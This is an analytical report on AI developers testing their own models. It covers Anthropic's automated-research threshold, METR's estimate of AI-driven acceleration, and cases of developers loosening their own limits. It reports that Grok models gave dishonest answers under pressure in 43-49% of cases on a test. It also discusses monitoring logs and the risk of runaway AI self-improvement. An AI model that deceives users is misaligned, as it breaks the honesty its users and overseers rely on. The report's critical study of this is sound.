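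The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could tip the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. At first MCAS needed to move the tail only slightly, at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, it could push the nose down repeatedly. Two of the aircraft crashed this way, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

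The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as a complete system. The FAA therefore understood too little of it to judge which parts it needed to review itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 changes to MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers did not.

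Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react to a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure. The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

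Delegation also has a good record. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, and much of their fleet had been certified under this system. A Transportation Department advisory committee concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The FAA could hardly have hired enough specialists to do all the work itself. But the committee's argument is a better defense of letting Boeing's engineers do the checking than of leaving the FAA's engineers uninformed.

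Congress kept delegation but changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it and give that employee an adviser inside the agency. A manufacturer must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA can't delegate the review of a new and critical design feature until it has examined the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Supervisors who interfere with the employees' work for the agency can face fines.

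The reform did not fully separate these employees from Boeing's management. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make retaliation harder, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

### When self-testing held up better

| | Who designs the test | Who can see the raw records | What a false result can cost |
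|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | The maker and its laboratory, within official guidelines | Government inspectors | Retesting, loss of the permit, prosecution |
| Bank models | The bank, within an official formula | Supervisors | Loan losses, a higher requirement, loss of permission to use the model |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer, against official standards | The regulator, if it knows what to ask for | Crashes, grounding, compensation, prosecution |
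| AI models | The developer, against its own thresholds | The developer and outsiders it admits | Harm from the model, lost trust, lawsuits |

In the other three industries, a public body decides at least part of what counts as an acceptable result, but this is mostly not true of AI testing. Anthropic and OpenAI publish marks for some of their biological tests, which is a start. However, they choose the marks and can disregard them, as Anthropic did when Mythos 5.1 exceeded both of its marks for novel weapons.

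Self-testing was also easier to correct when the firm kept complete records and outsiders could see them without needing the firm's cooperation. AI developers could easily keep such records, because software can log every test run, including the model version and the tools it had. A master list of all evaluations, like the one that pesticide laboratories keep, would reveal tests that a developer had left out of its system card. Giving outsiders independent access is harder. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026 that outsiders usually see private information under individual contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

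Measuring bias in self-testing also requires that the errors have observable effects. Behn and colleagues could measure the banks' bias because some borrowers default every year and those defaults can be counted. The harm from a pesticide that slightly slows children's learning can't be counted in the same way. Among AI dangers, hacking is closer to the banks' case. Errors about biological weapons are even harder to observe than errors about pesticides, because a model wrongly cleared as safe may never be misused.

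Large penalties were a weaker deterrent than one might expect. Boeing estimated in 2020 that the MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than a second sensor check or extra pilot training was likely to have cost. The company had a strong incentive to avoid the crisis, but the people making each decision had a schedule and a budget to meet, and apparently didn't expect a disaster. AI staff who are confident in their model would be in the same position, even if their company faced heavy liability.

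The output floor avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. An AI version would require certain safeguards for every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power, whatever its test results. Developers could use their own tests only to adjust the safeguards above that minimum. Anthropic did something similar when it restricted Mythos 5.1's help with risky biology despite finding the model below its threshold for novel weapons. But Anthropic chose that restriction and can lift it, which a bank can't do with its output floor.

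## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. It covers AI that takes over, or greatly speeds up, the work of building better AI. Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress there could make every other danger on its list arrive sooner.

Anthropic judged in February and August 2026 that it had not reached the threshold, and in November that it had. METR reviewed the evidence in both risk reports and spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data before the November judgment.

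### What would count as crossing it

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

The threshold is also reached if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. A doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

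Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress squares each year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally makes a threefold gain each year from more computing power and another threefold gain from better algorithms, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, which a developer progressing at double the rate would make in one year.

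AI assistants can improve algorithms more easily than they can supply chips. If computing power still only tripled each year, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27 in one year, which equals three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3³). Researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to achieve this, and Anthropic warns that doubling their productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

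The distinction matters because estimates of productivity are easier to find. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and even if he is right, Anthropic could have been well short of the threshold.

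### How the wording changed

The original threshold, from October 2024, covered AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic divided it into two levels. The first was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The second was dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling", the combined gain from computing power and algorithms. Anthropic said the update would clarify which abilities called for stronger safeguards than it had at the time.

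When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it replaced the two levels with a single threshold. The new threshold covered AI that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. In April, Anthropic changed how it would decide whether a model had reached it. The company described that month's revisions as mostly clarifications, but said this one included "some substantive changes" to make the test better reflect its intent.

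The July 2026 change addressed a question raised in discussion about whether AI meets the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restored it to the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the slowdown could continue to offset the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI, which speeds up the work further. The company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

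That reasoning makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. But the July wording also rules out one way of crossing the threshold, and Anthropic adopted it five weeks before publishing its next assessment.

### Sixteen employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". The company's tests did little to support this. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. The designer of another set had chosen 0.6 as the score below which a model could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the past year.

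The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the software around the model, Opus 4.6 would have a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. The employees said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. The median respondent estimated that the model had doubled their productivity.

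METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result.

Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even gentle follow-up biases a survey if only the people who gave worrying answers receive it, just as rechecking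 only the high scores biases a test.

The form's wording also suggested which answer Anthropic expected. Employees read that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had found in its own randomised trials that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

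Even a better survey would not have covered the whole threshold. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could accelerate enormously without any model being able to replace the whole staff. METR pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out this kind of acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own evaluations supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating research in a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original report. The verdict was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came from use after release, which isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

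### "Not yet twice as fast"

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was several months ahead of the company's usual trend. Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the jump, and *Autonomy Threat Models*, by hugobowne, summarises its reasons. Interviews with the people involved had traced the gains to specific human advances, and early claims of large research wins by AI had not held up when the company investigated them. The trend also reflected the work that had gone into building the model, not what the model could contribute afterwards. Finally, Anthropic judged that the roughly fourfold productivity gain it had observed was well below what would be needed to double the pace of progress.

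The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the company's models up to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This comparison leaves out any slowdown from other causes, so on Anthropic's own estimate the July change of wording did not change the verdict.

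The report also included a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. The company had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowered that model's score, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

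An 85% mark gives outsiders a number to watch, unlike the staff survey in the February report. But it applies only to replacing staff, and a model could speed up research a great deal while scoring below 85%. Anthropic also does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so outsiders can't run their own tests on the model that scored highest.

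Anthropic described a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a potential "early warning". It most feared a surge in which a year of AI progress equalled a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research as low, up from "very low" in the February report. The company's best tests of research tasks could no longer distinguish between strong models.

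METR also read a private version of the August report and other non-public data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

Anthropic's statement about the pace could still be true despite this criticism. "Not yet twice as fast" describes both a company moving 1.2 times as fast, which has plenty of time before it reaches the threshold, and one moving 1.95 times as fast, which may reach it with its next model. Readers of the public report needed a number to tell these cases apart. METR's assessment that the report understated the acceleration came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report.

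### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic report measures such as algorithmic efficiency, and METR could now examine some of them itself.

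METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests into one measure of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's broader judgement that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

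The table converts these figures into yearly gains, using Anthropic's example of a normal ninefold gain. If the pace rises by a factor of *r*, the yearly gain becomes 9ʳ. This assumes that the index rises in step with the effective gain in computing power, which may not be exactly true.

| Speed-up | Source | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Low end of METR's interval | 27-fold |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 42-fold |
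| 1.9 | METR's estimate | 65-fold |
| 2.0 | Anthropic's threshold | 81-fold |
| 2.8 | High end of METR's interval | 470-fold |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that models would soon make larger contributions on their own.

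Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In February the median employee had reported being twice as productive. The polls used different methods, but self-reported productivity appears to have risen about sixfold in eight months, while the measured pace of progress slightly less than doubled.

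### An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2

METR's interval includes values well below and well above 2, so it does not show whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The estimate can neither establish that Anthropic crossed the threshold nor rule it out, so the verdict depends on which of the two has to be proved.

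The figure also depends on which models the calculation includes. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but outsiders cannot access them.

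The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. But if AI was already speeding up the work in 2025, the rate without AI was lower than METR's baseline and the speed-up would be larger.

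METR named other reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The acceleration could look larger than it was because the early growth rate may have been unusually low and the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. It could also look smaller, because the index had sometimes risen more slowly than models' effects in the real world, as METR explains in the text translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some growth rates had also increased recently, which an average over the whole year would partly hide.

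Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, compared their report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is reasonable, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and a company already at 1.9 can expect to pass 2 if nothing major slows it down. METR had found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in that finding and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

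### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Some of the most important conclusions did, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

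Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about.

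Anthropic has a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies, because a description of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every rival, including careless ones. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which passages the company removed for safety and which for business reasons. METR's and Anthropic's researchers saw everything and were still unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but it would have let other specialists try to interpret it.

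Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. That would give elected officials the evidence without handing it to rivals, as long as they kept it confidential.

### Crossing the threshold on expectation

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. It therefore did not have to say whether it had already doubled its rate of progress.

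Companies don't usually disclose safety verdicts in securities filings, but Anthropic had an extra reason to do so. Investors can sue over misleading statements or important omissions in these filings, and METR had just told the public that the company was moving about twice as fast as before. The verdict was not entirely bad for business, since Anthropic sold shares to the public nine days later and buyers had reason to value rapid progress.

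The policy did not require the company to stop training models once it reached the threshold. Anthropic instead lists measures that it plans to have in place:

- ambitious security projects aimed at the best-resourced attackers in the world
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble from models or staff
- systematic assessments of how Claude behaves, including tests of whether the auditing methods work
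- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- risk reports on these measures, with review by at least one disinterested outside party

Some of the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are demanding, but the company treats all of them as public targets rather than hard commitments. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing the list and that completing it would not be enough.

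Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. It recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor any insider, including the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own promise to delay development until it can make this argument applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If all its competitors at this level can show strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them or delay development. But it expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

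The policy is also unclear about what Anthropic must do when it says it has met the threshold because of expected progress. It requires full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall pace and its expectations for future models, so a reader can't tell whether any current model counts as highly capable. The plan for outside review in the list above should apply either way, but the requirement for full review may not. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

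Anthropic then went further than the policy required. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

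Of the measures, the 14-day wait deals most directly with automated research, because it gives staff time to examine a model before that model helps build its successor. The training delay may have less effect than its length suggests, since smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

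## Changing a limit as models approach it

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research shortly before it next judged a model against it, and gave a sensible reason. But outsiders can't tell from a stated reason whether a developer loosened its own limit because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Some of the first thresholds probably did need correcting, since developers wrote them in 2023, before anyone had tried to apply one.

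### Five checks

Outsiders can't see a developer's motives, but they can often find answers to five questions:

1. Did the developer already know its models' results? A company that moves a limit after seeing the scores can place it just beyond them.
2. Which way did the limit move? One loosening means little, but first drafts should contain mistakes in both directions, so a long run of changes that all loosen is suspicious.
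3. Could the developer have given the same reason earlier? If the reason was just as good two years before, the cost of keeping the limit may be what prompted the change.
4. Who approved it? Approval means more when it comes from someone who loses nothing if the stricter limit stays.
5. Did the developer give anything up? A company that accepts a delay, an expense or an outside check is not just saving itself trouble.

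An honest developer will sometimes fail these checks, partly because people learn from test results, so a good correction to a limit often comes after them. Suppose that changes made for convenience fail each check 80% of the time and honest changes fail 40% of the time. An outsider who starts out thinking the two equally likely should put the odds that a change was made for convenience at two to one after one failure and, if the checks are independent, eight to one after three. Because the checks overlap, the real odds would rise more slowly.

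### Nine decisions, 2024–2026

| Date | Decision | Direction | Results already known? | Reason available earlier? | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint and drops its sixfold buffer and fixed tests | Mostly looser | Yes, but no model had crossed | Partly | Little, though it added a threshold for AI research |
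| Apr 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser | Probably, for its next model | Yes | It must announce any adjustment |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard | Looser | Probably | Yes | Nothing obvious |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applies that standard as a precaution | Tighter | Yes, but unclear | Not applicable | Money and some convenience for users |
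| Aug 2025 | xAI sets a 50% limit on dishonest answers | New limit | Yes | Not applicable | Nothing obvious |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic removes its promise to pause | Looser | Yes, but unclear | Mostly | It took on risk reports and public safety goals |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic lets its Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | Not applicable | Yes | Some control |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Nothing obvious |
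| Aug 2026 | OpenAI tightens controls before it is sure that Astra is Critical | Tighter | Preliminary | Not applicable | Training time and an earlier release |

The table includes the most disputed decisions and some of the clearest cases of caution, so the tally doesn't show how often developers loosen their limits. It omits who approved each decision because none required an outsider's approval.

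Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. From October 2024, that ability would only trigger further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold as a stopgap while it worked out what to worry about, and that it no longer thought this level of ability required the stronger safeguards. It dropped the sixfold buffer because there was no scientific way to determine how large a buffer should be. That was true, but the company could have kept the old figure until it had a better one. The EPA still uses safety factors that it admits were first chosen rather arbitrarily.

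The same revision widened an exception that received less attention. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe. After October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

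The change of 14 May 2025 does worst on the five checks. Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days before first applying the standard, the company widened the exception to sophisticated insiders in general. It argued that the biological danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has said that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. This suggests that the schedule also mattered, although Anthropic's published explanation mentions only the risk.

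Yet on 22 May Anthropic applied the rest of the standard to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. It could have argued that the evidence was too weak to require this, as a company looking only for the least demanding reading of its own rules would have done.

The May 2026 rewording is harder to classify. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Replacing an expert is harder than helping one, but the newer threshold also covers teams much smaller than a state programme. Anthropic said only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The wording mattered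 by September, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, citing the difference between short tasks and a specialist's whole job.

### A limit drawn above the score

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach and published a number. In its risk management framework of 20 August 2025, it promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as its belief. This was a deployment threshold, because it concerned how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

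xAI published a model card for Grok 4 with the same date, and it gave the model's dishonesty rate as 43%. Grok 4 had been on sale since July. xAI therefore almost certainly knew the score when it announced the limit, and a limit of 40% would have put its main product in breach on the first day. In November, it reported rates of 49% for Grok 4.1 when the model reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives a score near 50% a margin of about three points either way, so a result of 49% can't show that the true rate is below the limit.

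A numerical limit is easier to check than Anthropic's "significantly help", because anyone can see how close a model is to it. But the precision did not make xAI's limit protective, and xAI gave no good reason to accept a model that is dishonest in just under half of such cases.

### Why promises to stop are hard to keep

Most thresholds placed little burden on developers when they wrote them, because no model was close to reaching them. The burden comes later, when a model crosses the limit and the company has to hold back something customers want. Economists call this a commitment problem, where people can sincerely make a promise and later have good reasons of their own to break it.

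Suppose that breaking a public promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust, staff and customers. If a pause would cost $200 million, the company does better by keeping its word. Three years later the business has grown, and the same pause would cost $5 billion. Now the company does better by breaking the promise, even if everyone who made it was sincere. If the company can instead rewrite the promise, with a careful explanation, and lose only $300 million in trust, it does better by keeping the original promise only when a pause would cost less than $300 million.

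Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a blunter version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies. Yudkowsky could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies break expensive safety promises as soon as they have to pay for them. This is one critic's recollection, and developers have since accepted some costly delays. But the arithmetic explains why even well-meaning companies would do this.

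### Removing the promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, and now starts from lighter ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

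Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Some employees had used it to answer critics and to explain why they could work there in good conscience. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic therefore got the benefits of a firm promise, then claimed the freedom to change it. Mowshowitz doesn't argue that Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it needed to use it. But he concludes that outsiders should treat its new commitments as statements of intent.

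Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded much of this. He wrote that many staff, including him, had made the commitments sound more binding than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He also said that employees could read early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. During that year, outsiders were still making decisions based on a promise that Anthropic staff were working to replace. A developer could easily avoid this by announcing when it starts to reconsider a limit.

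Karnofsky helped devise safety frameworks in 2023 and always expected Anthropic to revise its first one with experience. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious version had he known that people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. The drawback of holding companies strictly to their first drafts is that they can respond by promising less. He also argues that demanding but achievable goals change a company's behaviour more than impossible ones. He thinks Anthropic's filters against weapons questions improved because the policy gave many teams a target they could reach.

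Karnofsky's best argument is that the old policy made it harder to judge the tests impartially. If a model crossed one of the highest thresholds, the policy required protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Finding that a model had crossed one could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that none had. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. But he is an insider describing the bias that critics of self-testing predict, and by his account, promising a harsher response makes it worse.

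Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026, when crossing the automated-research threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to stop, the company announced that it had crossed it. METR's report five days earlier may have influenced the announcement more, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the policy change. The announcement also led to much less than the old policy would have required. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure in another way, by keeping the requirement to stop and letting someone who wouldn't bear the burden of stopping decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

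The removal does poorly on timing, one of the five checks. Anthropic already had unclear results on biology and AI research when it dropped the promise. Its main reason, that pausing alone would help less careful rivals, was familiar in 2023, when METR's original proposal for such policies suggested an exception for that case. Experience had added some new reasons, chiefly that test results stayed ambiguous for longer than expected. Anthropic also says it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. Quietly weakening the definitions would have been worse than openly dropping the promise, even though it would have drawn less criticism.

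### The marginal risk argument

Both companies have also written policies for cases where a rival is less careful. A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what would exist without it. If attackers can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict filters on a second model will annoy its customers and stop few attacks.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, attackers need only one of them, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the chance would still be 10%. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five together cause the entire 10% risk.

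The argument also works only when one model can substitute for another. An attacker who wants help with a weapon can switch models, but an accident prevented inside one company doesn't happen inside another instead. If five companies each run an internal model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster by its own actions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company stopped, that chance would fall by almost two percentage points. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability can't use the argument at all, because no rival's model poses that danger yet.

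OpenAI added its version in April 2025, announcing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the new framework came out right before the o3 model. OpenAI didn't need the clause for o3, which it judged to be below the High level.

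The framework's full clause is stricter than the headline because it requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions should prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but they still let the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI may loosen its safeguards. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself.

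A less noticed passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more. It lists the baseline risk from rivals' models among the factors the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when that factor changes the decision, so a marginal risk argument could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

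In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It didn't invoke the clause when it announced Astra's release.

Anthropic requires more disclosure. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument to go ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. That would stop readers from assuming its models are safe because they are no worse than others.

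### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic's broader defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. The careful company would also lose access to the most advanced models for its safety research, and some of its influence over regulation. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity. He expects the public would dismiss a lone pause as alarmism while the evidence of danger remains unclear. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

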